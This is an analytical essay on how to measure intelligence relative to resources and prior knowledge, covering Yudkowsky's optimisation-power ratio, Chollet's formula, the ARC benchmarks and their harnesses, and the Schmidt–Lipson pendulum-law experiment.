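Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense, even if Yudkowsky's bits were a good measure of output. He recommended the economist's production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labour and machinery, and doubling the labour alone will not usually double the harvest. With such a function you can work out how much the output changes when you change one input and keep the others fixed.

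Measuring intelligence this way requires someone to group diverse tasks and inputs into manageable categories, and then decide which of the inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". Researchers have studied how people's output varies with IQ when their other inputs are in a normal range. Hanson called even this pretty hard, and did not see how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

A program that draws candidates at random and keeps the best shows the problem with dividing by computation. After 1,000 draws, its best candidate will typically be in about the top thousandth, which gives a score of about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per draw. After a million draws, it will have about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per draw. The ratio has fallen by a factor of 500 although the program hasn't changed, so the ratio can't measure how well designed the program is. The production function avoids this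 problem because it keeps the whole curve of score against computation.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he called dividing by resources "a very naive method". He imagined two minds with the same preferences, working in the same domain. One gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and the other gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he said the second is probably the more optimised mind.

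Comparing the minds with the random program shows why. If each operation were one draw, a trillion draws would give the program about 40 bits, so the first mind might be doing no better than chance. Doubling the draws would add only one more bit. Reaching 80 bits by chance would take 2<sup>80</sup> draws, about 600 billion times the two trillion operations the second mind used.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's alternative, the rate at which output rises with one input, is still an output divided by a resource, and he asked whether it was much less naive than dividing the totals. He was right that a rate at one point on the curve is also a single ratio, and for the random program it falls in much the same way. But Hanson could answer that he wanted the whole function, and the rate is only one property of it.

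Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that you can only divide by things that are interchangeable, as computing cycles are. The memories that go into an essay are not interchangeable, so if someone draws on a thousand unique memories to write a unique essay, it is unclear how to measure how much they used or how well they did. Economists compare unlike goods by their market prices. In Yudkowsky's view, this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Market prices also can't measure how smart a whole economy is, since a more powerful system might value the same resources very differently.

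He considered using the mind's own valuation of its resources. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had pointed out that a well-run AI should balance its resources so that moving a little computing power between tasks brings no gain. Expected utility then serves as a common measure of what each resource is worth to the AI. But an observer can't assume that the AI is well run. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, the memory may really be twice as valuable, or the mind may be twice as bad at using its processor. A later reader raised a similar problem for energy. The energy in atomic nuclei is useless to anyone who can't release it, so what counts as a resource depends partly on the intelligence of whoever has it.

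That left comparing systems' performance with the same resources, and Yudkowsky said he might have to be content with a partial ordering. One system ranks above another if it does at least as well with every budget and better with some. If neither meets that condition, they have no ranking. Suppose one program reaches 40 bits after a trillion operations and never improves, while another stays at zero until two trillion operations and then reaches 80 bits. The first is better with a budget of one trillion and the second with two trillion, so neither is more intelligent overall. One reader suggested that the ability to use additional resources might be one dimension of intelligence. That would favour the second program, but only by giving larger budgets more weight.

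For some purposes a partial ordering is enough. It ranks human engineers above natural selection without anyone having to calculate how many times more intelligent they are.

### Is efficiency what "intelligence" means?

Another objection is that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. One commenter compared a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level with a mobile phone that thinks at a second-grade level and uses a thousandth of the resources. In ordinary English we would call the supercomputer more intelligent and the phone more efficient, just as we distinguish an engine's power from its efficiency. Another commenter said that contests between Go programs often make the same distinction, since entrants bring their own hardware and get little credit for using a slow computer.

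Both comments are right about how people use the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky offered his definition as the wisest use of the word, so the comments don't refute it, but they do make "intelligence" an odd name for what he was measuring. He said that anyone who wants to talk about raw impact can talk about optimisation power directly. For judging how dangerous an AI might be, the supercomputer's greater capability matters more than the phone's efficiency, and one reader of *How to measure optimisation power* wrote that we probably care more about optimisation power than about intelligence. Efficiency is more informative for predicting what a design will do on next year's hardware.

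The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, kept efficiency in its working definition of intelligence. In 2013, MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* considered two agents that are equally good at getting what they prefer, one of which needs far more resources. They have the same optimisation power, but the one that uses fewer resources seems to be optimising more intelligently. A footnote describes this as still pretty vague, and suggests averaging over a standard set of preferences and environments with a penalty for resource use. The average could be weighted by what we care about, so that doing science would count for more than painting abstract art.

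### Two formal versions

The footnote refers readers to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had already written down a measure of this kind. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he adapted a definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence" lets you choose the weights for environments and for goals, and his "efficient" version also divides by the resources used. Leaving out the time allowed for each goal, the efficient version is:

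efficient pragmatic general intelligence = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × η(Q) × V ÷ Q

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and amounts of resources Q. The weight ν(μ) is how much an environment counts, and γ(g, μ) is how much a goal counts in that environment. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal. Q combines computing time, memory and energy in one number, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount.

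This formula accounts for "cross-domain" ability, since an agent that succeeds in only one environment gets only that environment's share of the score. But it doesn't specify how to convert between memory and time in Q, which was Hanson's problem. It also gives hard tasks very little influence. Suppose two tasks have equal weight and full success on each is worth 1, but the easy one requires 1 unit of computation and the hard one requires a million. An agent that solves only the easy task scores 0.5, while an agent that solves both scores 0.5000005, an increase of one part in a million.

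José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, limit the time instead of dividing by it. Their test puts an agent in a series of environments and lets it act for a fixed period of physical time in each. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the score for one environment is the average over the n interactions that the agent completes before time runs out:

average reward = (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n

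The test starts with very simple environments and very short periods. It allows more time as it goes on and moves to more complex environments when the agent does well. You can therefore stop it at any point and have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The complexity of an environment includes both its description length and the time needed to compute it.

Because the limit is in seconds, a faster computer can help an agent, for example by giving it more interactions to learn from. Speed alone does not help, because the environments are balanced so that random behaviour has an expected reward of zero. A desk calculator that acts at random would still have an expected average of zero if it ran a billion times faster. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe avoid both the arbitrary exchange rates and the neglect of tasks that need a lot of computation, but their score describes an agent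 together with its hardware. This is closer to measuring the complete system, as Tyler's opponent wanted, than to Barta's count of operations.

### Accuracy per watt

More recent proposals apply the idea to language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's accuracy on a set of tasks by the electrical power it draws. They tested more than 20 models small enough to run on local machines such as laptops, using eight kinds of processor and a million real questions. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The same models achieved at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt on data-centre processors as on local ones, so the measure depends on both the model and the processor.

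Accuracy per watt also ignores how long an answer takes, because a watt is a rate of energy use. A machine that draws 50 watts and gets 80% of its answers right scores 0.016 per watt whether it takes one second or ten per question, though it uses ten times as much energy when it takes ten. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also recorded the energy and delay for every question, so readers can see the difference. And because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, improving from 50% can at most double the numerator, even if the last few questions are far harder than all the others.

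In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues (2025) define a model's density as the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that a reference series of models would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. This compares parameter counts instead of dividing a test score by a resource. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 4 billion has a density of 2. They estimated that the highest density among openly available models doubles about every three and a half months.

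Converting the achievement into an amount of the resource avoids the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about 40 and 80 bits, because it does not require assuming that twice the score means twice the achievement. However, the result depends on the choice of reference models. Both ratios also leave out the computation used in training. A model that learned the answer to a test question during training can reproduce it with very little computation, and both ratios count that answer in full, just as the ratio of bits to steps did for the program with the hidden number typed in.

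## Counting what a system already knew

If a measure of intelligence divides only by computation, an unintelligent person who knows the password to an abandoned bank account can get a very high score. Suppose the password is twelve characters drawn at random from a set of 64. There are 2<sup>72</sup> possible passwords, so getting into the account scores 72 bits. He needs only one attempt, while someone who had to guess would need about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> on average.

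Instead of dividing by resources, Yudkowsky proposed measuring the prior cognitive optimisation needed for the same result. Taken literally, this leaves the idiot's score at 72 bits, because for him to open the account in one attempt, something must already have singled out one password from 2<sup>72</sup>, which is 72 bits of selection. Dividing his 72 bits by the prior optimisation, as in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, gives 72 ÷ 72, or one bit for every bit he was given.

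Dividing by the optimisation already put into a system is an improvement, but it has two problems. Nobody optimised natural selection in advance, so its divisor is zero and its score infinite, although Yudkowsky used it as his example of design without intelligence. Division also gives different scores to systems that add the same number of bits. A system that starts with 10 bits and achieves 20 scores 2, while one that starts with 1,000 and achieves 1,010 scores 1.01.

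It's also unclear what the prior optimisation was in the idiot's case. The bank's computer drew the password at random and somebody told it to him. Nobody searched for it, so almost no work was done, but he still received 72 bits of information about how to get the money. Barta's complaint about the machine that starts with 89 of the 90 bits was also about information, and it would apply even if the builders had found those bits without any effort.

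### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a measure of intelligence on information of this kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it built-in knowledge or training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

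In his set-up, the system doesn't perform the final test itself. It goes through a training phase, in which it meets situations from the task and gets feedback, and it produces a "skill program". The skill program then has to deal with new situations on its own. For a system that needs to reach a sufficient level of skill on each task, the formula is:

I<sub>IS,scope</sub> = Avg<sub>T ∈ scope</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> × θ<sub>T</sub> × Σ<sub>C ∈ Cur(T)</sub> ( P<sub>C</sub> × GD<sub>IS,T,C</sub> ÷ (P<sub>IS,T</sub> + E<sub>IS,T,C</sub>) ) ]

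- I is the intelligence of the system IS over the scope, which is the set of tasks you have chosen to judge it on.
- Avg is the average over the tasks T in that set.
- θ<sub>T</sub> is the level of skill that counts as sufficient on task T.
- ω<sub>T</sub> is a weight for how much you value that level of skill. It also puts the skill scores of different tasks on a common scale.
- C is a curriculum, meaning everything the system goes through in one course of training. Cur(T) is the set of curricula that get the system to θ<sub>T</sub>, and P<sub>C</sub> is the probability of each.
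- GD is the generalisation difficulty, P<sub>IS,T</sub> is the system's priors, and E is its experience.

Chollet expresses the last three as shares of the description length of a solution. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches θ<sub>T</sub>, and let K(S | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult x for free. If IS<sub>0</sub> is the system before training, IS<sub>t</sub> the system at step t, and data<sub>t</sub> what it receives at that step, then:

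priors = [K(S) − K(S | IS<sub>0</sub>)] ÷ K(S)

experience = Σ<sub>t</sub> [K(S | IS<sub>t</sub>) − K(S | IS<sub>t</sub>, data<sub>t</sub>)] ÷ K(S)

generalisation difficulty = K(S | R, IS<sub>0</sub>) ÷ K(S)

R is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations. If R also solves the real task, the difficulty is zero. If R is no help at all and the system started with nothing useful, the difficulty is 1. The priors measure only information about the solution, so a chess learner that happens to contain an encyclopedia of botany doesn't lose anything by it. (Chollet also gives a second version of the formula, which replaces the sufficient skill with the highest skill the system can reach.)

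With one task, one curriculum, and the weight, skill and difficulty all set to 1, a learner with priors of 0.8 and experience of 0.1 scores 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11. A learner with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3 scores 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 2.5. The second learner scores higher because it reached the same skill with a smaller total of priors and experience.

Holding the difficulty at 1 is a simplification. By Chollet's definitions, it can be at most 1 minus the priors, because what the system knows at the start also shortens the description of the solution in the numerator. With the difficulty at its maximum, the first learner scores 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, and the second scores 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. The ratio between their scores grows from about two to about ten.

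Barta's machine scores very low, at most 0.011. It starts with 89 of the 90 bits, so its priors are 89/90 and the difficulty is at most 1/90. It receives the last bit as experience, which brings the denominator to 1. A machine that started with none of the bits and received each of them once would also have a denominator of 1, but its difficulty, and so its score, could be anything up to 1. The village idiot scores zero because he starts with the entire password and has nothing left to generalise.

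The denominator is 1 for both of those machines, and it couldn't be lower (apart from a small constant). A deterministic program can't output more information than it took in, so if it ends up with S, its priors and experience must add up to at least 1. The totals of 0.9 and 0.4 in the simplified case are possible only for a learner that guesses luckily or finds a longer program that works just as well. The total exceeds 1 when a learner has to receive the same information more than once. If it fails to take in 90 bits the first time and needs to see them again, those bits count twice in its experience.

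Among learners that never need telling twice, then, prior knowledge lowers the score only through the numerator. The denominator picks out the slow learners.

Chollet's formula has no term for computation, though he mentions the efficiency of computation, time and energy as possible refinements. A learner could therefore search through billions of hypotheses without lowering its score. The formula deals with Barta's complaint about the 89 bits but not the one about the search, which Yudkowsky's ratio covers.

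### Nobody can calculate the terms

Description length is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return the length of the shortest program that produces it. You can only get upper bounds, by finding shorter programs. But the priors depend on the difference between two lengths, and upper bounds on both don't bound the difference. Suppose the shortest known program for a solution has 100 bits, and the shortest known program that can consult the system has 20. The priors seem to be 0.8. If someone then finds a 25-bit program that works without the system, the estimate falls to 0.2, even though the system hasn't changed. A shorter program that consults the system would raise it again.

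The lengths also depend on the programming language, which matters most when the solutions are short, as they are in puzzles.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a partly conversational commentary on Chollet's paper, makes a broader version of this complaint. It expresses doubt that anyone has ever measured generalisation, and suggests that maximising generalisation would probably lead to a trivial case with no interesting theorems.

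The best reply to the complaint about computability is that you don't need the values to compare two systems. If both have the same priors, experience and difficulty, these terms cancel, and the system with more skill scores higher whatever the numbers are. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems that share a scope of tasks and have similar priors and experience. Nobody would then calculate a value such as I = 2.5, and the formula would be a list of things a test has to hold constant. I think this reply answers the complaint, but it makes the comparison depend entirely on whether the test holds those things constant.

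### Where priors end and experience begins

Measuring what a system knew at the start requires choosing when the start was. Under *Optimization*, a commenter called Will pointed out that someone with the same genes could hit very different targets growing up in the early 1900s and growing up today. Will wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could make at best a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he spoke of optimisation processes rather than optimisers. A nuclear power plant, he said, takes an economy and a history of science, though a good deal of the effort comes at the end. Will then asked how much of the universe you have to include before the power of a process has a unique value, and whether someone who creates a friendly AI is as powerful as the AI.

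Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so moving the starting line shifts information from one to the other and can leave the total unchanged, but only if the learner never needs to see the same information twice. Suppose a task's solution has 100 bits. A language model learned 80 of them from its training text, where it had to see them 50 times, and it gets the other 20 from the examples in the test. If you count the training as experience, the formula's denominator is 50 × 0.8 + 0.2, or 40.2. If you count the trained model as the starting point, the denominator is 0.8 + 0.2, or 1. With the difficulty held fixed, the second choice makes the same model look about forty times more intelligent, because it leaves out the 49 repeat viewings.

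When the learner is a person, the priors she is born with also count once, however many generations they took to evolve. Schooling can count either as prior knowledge or as part of the learning being measured. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent more than fifteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Whether her learning looks efficient depends on whether those years count as part of her training.

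Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on such knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They changed the graphics of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects or tell which surfaces they could stand on, but left the way the game worked unchanged. The time people took to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. A learning program tested on a smaller game was largely unaffected when the researchers removed the meaning of the objects, because the program had never used that meaning.

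Chollet also distinguishes prior knowledge about the world, such as what a face looks like, from "meta-learning" priors, such as the assumptions that the world is modular and that things are continuous in space and time. He doesn't want a test to control for meta-learning priors, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. That is reasonable as a description of what we want to measure, but his formula counts both kinds the same way. If an assumption of continuity shortens the description of a solution by five bits, the formula counts five bits of priors.

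There is no neutral place to draw the line between prior knowledge and experience, but we can ask everyone in a comparison to draw it in the same place and say where that is. *PotARCin* (2026), a test built on Chollet's puzzles, explicitly treats the examples within each puzzle as the experience and excludes the system's longer training from its definition of acquiring a skill.

### When only performance matters

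A hospital that wants software to read X-rays should buy whichever program reads them best, whether it learned from a hundred images or ten million. To this buyer, prior knowledge is an asset, and a measure that penalizes it looks perverse. Giving a blank learner half of a solution in advance lowers its maximum difficulty from 1 to 0.5, even though any user would say the learner had improved.

Chollet treats skill and intelligence as different properties, so he wouldn't dispute what the hospital should buy. His measure matters when the tasks will change. If the hospital gets a new kind of scanner next year, the program that needed only a hundred images will probably adapt sooner, which you can't infer from its current accuracy. Barta can likewise complain about the 89 bits and still want a prior that favours our universe, because his complaint is about how much credit a machine deserves,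 not which machine to build.

### A test that tries to hold priors fixed

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet made the tasks by hand and kept some of them private, so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for those specific tasks.

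Since nobody can measure the priors, ARC tries to limit what knowledge is useful. Its tasks are supposed to need only "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists attribute to infants and very young children. The list has four parts:

- objects, which hold together, persist, and affect one another by contact
- goals, as when a line takes the shortest way out of a maze
- small numbers, with counting, comparing and simple addition
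- basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside something

No task requires language or facts about the world, so an English speaker has no advantage over a Japanese speaker, and a system that has memorised an encyclopedia should have none over one that hasn't.

ARC's weakness is that it fixes the knowledge a task requires without controlling how much the solver already has. Someone who has practised on ten thousand similar grids knows much more than an infant about which rules are likely. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a program that generates new examples imitating ARC's tasks, and a developer with enough computing power can train on as many as they like. Chollet had warned that developers could raise a system's skill this way without making it more intelligent, and keeping the test tasks private doesn't prevent it.

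People also bring more than core knowledge. They have learned from other puzzles that somebody designed this one, that it has one intended answer, and that an odd multicoloured shape in the corner is probably a key to the rest. Chollet listed this among ARC's weaknesses. He wasn't sure that ARC had captured innate human knowledge, whose nature is an open question. He also acknowledged that ARC doesn't quantify how much generalisation each task requires, so it leaves out the numerator of his formula.

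AI systems have come close to the maximum score on the original version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and later work has examined what such scores show. *PotARCin* asks whether a system that solves a task has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems or has only produced the right grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and presents this as support for Chollet. The finding does support his view that accuracy isn't enough, but the survey compares cost with performance, and his formula doesn't include money. A system could be very cheap to run because its developers had already spent heavily on practice data.

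### Counting actions

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring used at the release. For each level, the score is:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1

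The human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. An AI that scores 63% may therefore have finished every level, using about 26% more actions than the human on each.

This is closer to Chollet's definition than the grids were. Each action gives the player something new to observe, so the number of actions roughly measures experience, and the score falls as experience rises. The score still doesn't include priors. It doesn't include computation either, because only actions that change the state of the game count, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves.

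The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also has to decide what counts as part of the system. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves, and a harness can contain knowledge. In tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Whoever wrote the harness had already done the learning for the first game. The foundation kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the people who had built software around it.

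### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made the question harder because the outside help it received wasn't knowledge of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at $19,000. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

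OpenAI had argued for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

By Chollet's definition, the adapter adds almost nothing to the priors, because a rule for compressing old messages contains no information about how any particular game works. It affects how much the model retains of what it has already seen. A model that forgets has to learn the same things again, which counts as more experience. So OpenAI has a reasonable case that the Standard harness handicaps Astra. The hand-made harness at Duke was useless on an unfamiliar game, whereas the adapter helped across the whole set.

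The 99.9% is a score for Astra and the adapter together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The headline comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was misleading because Sol used the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give only about 23%, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's result.

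Yudkowsky's ratio leads to a similar conclusion. A reader called Nominull had objected that, if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man becomes less intelligent as soon as he loses his limbs. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, and that intelligence is how efficiently he uses his time, processing, memory, senses and limbs. On that view, the adapter's extra memory is a resource and belongs in the divisor. But TNW reports that, on the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Astra would therefore probably score higher on efficiency with the adapter too.

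None of these figures accounts for what Astra knew before it played. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but the result is impressive by either. Whether it shows efficient learning in Chollet's sense depends on how much of the solutions Astra had already learned in training. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games, much of what looks like quick learning happened before the test. Keeping the test games secret rules out memorised answers, but not practice on similar games.

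## The double-pendulum experiment and the knowledge built into it

Outsiders can't list all the knowledge GPT-6 Astra had before its first test game, but they can come much closer to a full list for the pendulum program that Barta and SforSingularity argued about, because its makers published their data and search settings. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, claimed that the program had discovered laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

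### How the program searched

Schmidt and Lipson used standard equipment from undergraduate physics courses: an air track with one or two sliding masses between springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. The double pendulum was the hardest because it moves chaotically at high energies. They put infrared markers on each device, set it moving and recorded it with motion-tracking cameras. For the double pendulum, they projected the markers' positions onto the plane of the swing, calculated the angle of each arm, and smoothed the readings to estimate angular velocities. The program received 1,520 samples, each containing two angles and two angular velocities.

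The program built equations from these variables, constants, and five operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine). An equation could have up to 128 nodes, each an operation, a variable or a constant. The program started with random equations and kept a population of 2,048, spread over 32 processor cores. It made new equations by altering a node at random or by splicing two equations together, and it kept the ones that scored better.

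The difficult part was deciding what to score. Any set of data has endless worthless invariants. For example, sin<sup>2</sup>x + cos<sup>2</sup>x always equals 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x<sup>2</sup>) hardly changes whatever x does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required an equation to predict how the variables change relative to one another. With two variables, the calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate Δx/Δy, the change in x for each unit of change in y, from the measurements.
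2. Differentiate the candidate expression f. If f stays constant, then dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y) ÷ (∂f/∂x).
3. Compare the two values at each of the N data points, and calculate the score:

score = −(1/N) × Σ log(1 + |Δx/Δy − dx/dy|)

A perfect score is zero. If a point moving around a circle is at x = 3, y = 4, the data will show x falling by 4/3 for each unit that y rises. The expression x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup> predicts −8/6, which matches the data. The expression 4.56 + 1/(100 + x<sup>2</sup>) doesn't contain y, so it predicts zero. The expression sin<sup>2</sup>x + cos<sup>2</sup>x gives zero divided by zero, so it predicts nothing.

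### The laws it found

For each device, the program returned about ten equations, ranging from short and rough to long and accurate, and the researchers chose one by hand. With the double pendulum, accuracy jumped at 32 nodes and barely improved after that. The equation at the jump was the conservation of energy:

k<sub>1</sub>ω<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + k<sub>2</sub>ω<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + k<sub>3</sub>ω<sub>1</sub>ω<sub>2</sub>cos(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>) − k<sub>4</sub>cos θ<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>5</sub>cos θ<sub>2</sub> = constant

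Here θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the angles of the arms, ω<sub>1</sub> and ω<sub>2</sub> are their angular velocities, and the k's depend on the masses and lengths.

The kind of law the program found depended on the variables it was given. Given only the positions of the single pendulum, it found the equation of a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law.

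The search took a few minutes for the simplest device and about 30 hours, or nearly 1,000 core-hours, for the double pendulum. SforSingularity's guess of "hours or minutes" was therefore reasonable for the simple devices but low for the double pendulum. When Schmidt and Lipson started the double-pendulum search with terms from the laws of the simpler devices, it took 7 to 8 hours.

### What the experimenters supplied

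Barta listed three ways the team had helped the machine: they had reduced a huge amount of visual data to a few variables, chosen heavy parts and short runs so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the machine to look for invariants. He considered the last instruction fair in itself, since you could give the same rule to a general-purpose AI. But he objected that looking for invariants rarely helps in an average situation, and the team had picked a situation where it would.

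The paper largely supports him. A person had worked out that two angles describe the whole device, which is most of what you need to know about its geometry. Schmidt and Lipson report some damping, so air resistance was small but not absent. If it had been large, the energy calculated from the four variables would have fallen steadily, and the equation would not have held.

The researchers also gave the program help that Barta didn't mention. When it had only data from chaotic motion, it settled on the conservation of angular momentum, which is approximately true at speeds where gravity matters little. Given only data from gentle swings, it settled on approximations for small angles. It found the exact energy law after the researchers combined the two kinds of data.

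Sine and cosine were valuable too. Without cosine, the program used a sine shifted by a quarter-turn instead. Without either, it described the single pendulum with ω<sup>2</sup> + 9.7108θ<sup>2</sup> − 0.7042θ<sup>4</sup>. The θ terms are within half a percent of the correct potential energy at 40 degrees, but about 30% too low when the pendulum points straight up.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, argued that the scoring formula contained physics as well. They proved that the published formula for more than two variables gives every equation the same score, so they inferred that the program had used a different one. Their reconstruction requires the position and velocity terms for one coordinate to cancel as the system moves. Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, imply that energy meets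 this requirement in suitable coordinates. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the claim of no prior knowledge appears to be false. *Science* rejected their comment, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to their earlier note, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009).

If their reconstruction is right, the objection is stronger for the double pendulum than for the single one. With one coordinate, the condition only requires the expression to stay constant, which assumes no particular physics. The condition assumes more when there are two arms, because a quantity can also stay constant when a gain in one arm's terms offsets a loss in the other's.

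### Was it 5% intelligence?

Barta's remark about 89 of the 90 bits is too harsh if taken literally. Schmidt and Lipson estimated that their program was searching about 10<sup>108</sup> possible equations, which is 359 bits for 128 nodes, or 2.8 bits per node. At that rate, the 32 nodes of the energy law take about 90 bits, the same as Barta's number. This estimate is rough because it ignores the values of the constants and counts different ways of writing the same law separately. Once the program had the variables, the operations and the scoring formula, it found the form of the law on its own.

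But those 90 bits cover only the work that people left for the program. Yudkowsky didn't calculate his verdict of "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo", but if the program's 90 bits were 5% of the total, people would have supplied the other 1,710 bits, about as much as 214 characters of computer code. A program that finds two swinging arms in a video and calculates their angles would almost certainly be longer than that. So the 5% figure gives the program too much credit if the task starts with video, and too little if it starts with a table of angles.

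### Which help should count

A measure of intelligence relative to prior knowledge shouldn't count all of this help in the same way, because some of it ruled out hypotheses, some improved the data, and some defined the program's task.

| What Schmidt and Lipson supplied | What it did | Should it count as prior knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Angles and velocities instead of video | Shrank the hypothesis space | Yes, if the task starts with video |
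| Five operations and a limit of 128 nodes | Shrank the hypothesis space | Yes |
| Terms from simpler laws, in the faster run | Favoured part of the hypothesis space | Yes, unless the earlier searches are part of the test |
| The final choice among about ten equations | Shrank the hypothesis space | Yes, up to 3.3 bits |
| Heavy parts and little air resistance | Improved the data | No |
| A mixture of chaotic and gentle motion | Improved the data | No, it is experience |
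| The instruction to look for an invariant | Set the goal | No |
| The scoring formula for several variables | Set the goal and perhaps shrank the hypothesis space | Yes, for any physics it contains |

The goal should not count as prior knowledge, because every contestant needs to know the task and a human physicist would get the same instruction. However, a formula that states the goal can also reveal part of the answer, and that part should count.

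Clean data mainly reduces the computation a learner needs. Schmidt and Lipson's program needed about a tenth as much computation for a simulated double pendulum, which had no measurement noise, as for a real one. If two learners get the same clean data, neither has an advantage, so the comparison needs no adjustment for it. But the result then shows only what a learner can do with clean data. It isn't evidence that the program could discover that motion is simpler without air, because the program never had to.

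Choosing the final equation should require very little prior knowledge. In all the experiments, the exact law was the equation at the jump in accuracy, so a simple rule could have made the choice instead of a person.

### Evidence about harder laws

SforSingularity's defence was that success on an easy problem still makes it more likely that a superintelligence could solve very hard ones.

The strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the result would be if he were wrong about superintelligence. If you gave the program a 95% chance of succeeding assuming he is right and a 90% chance assuming he is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, or 0.08 bits. Vassar was right that this is more than nothing, but Yudkowsky was nearly right that it was no support. SforSingularity admitted that the result surprised him, so it may have been stronger evidence for him. If his probabilities had been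 60% and 30%, it would have been worth one bit.

Another reason not to extrapolate is that, according to Schmidt and Lipson, the worst-case search time grows exponentially with the complexity of the law. If the time doubled with every five additional nodes, a law with 132 nodes would take 2<sup>20</sup> times as long as the double pendulum's, or about 3,600 years on the same computers. A superintelligence would presumably use a better method, in which case the speed of this one is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

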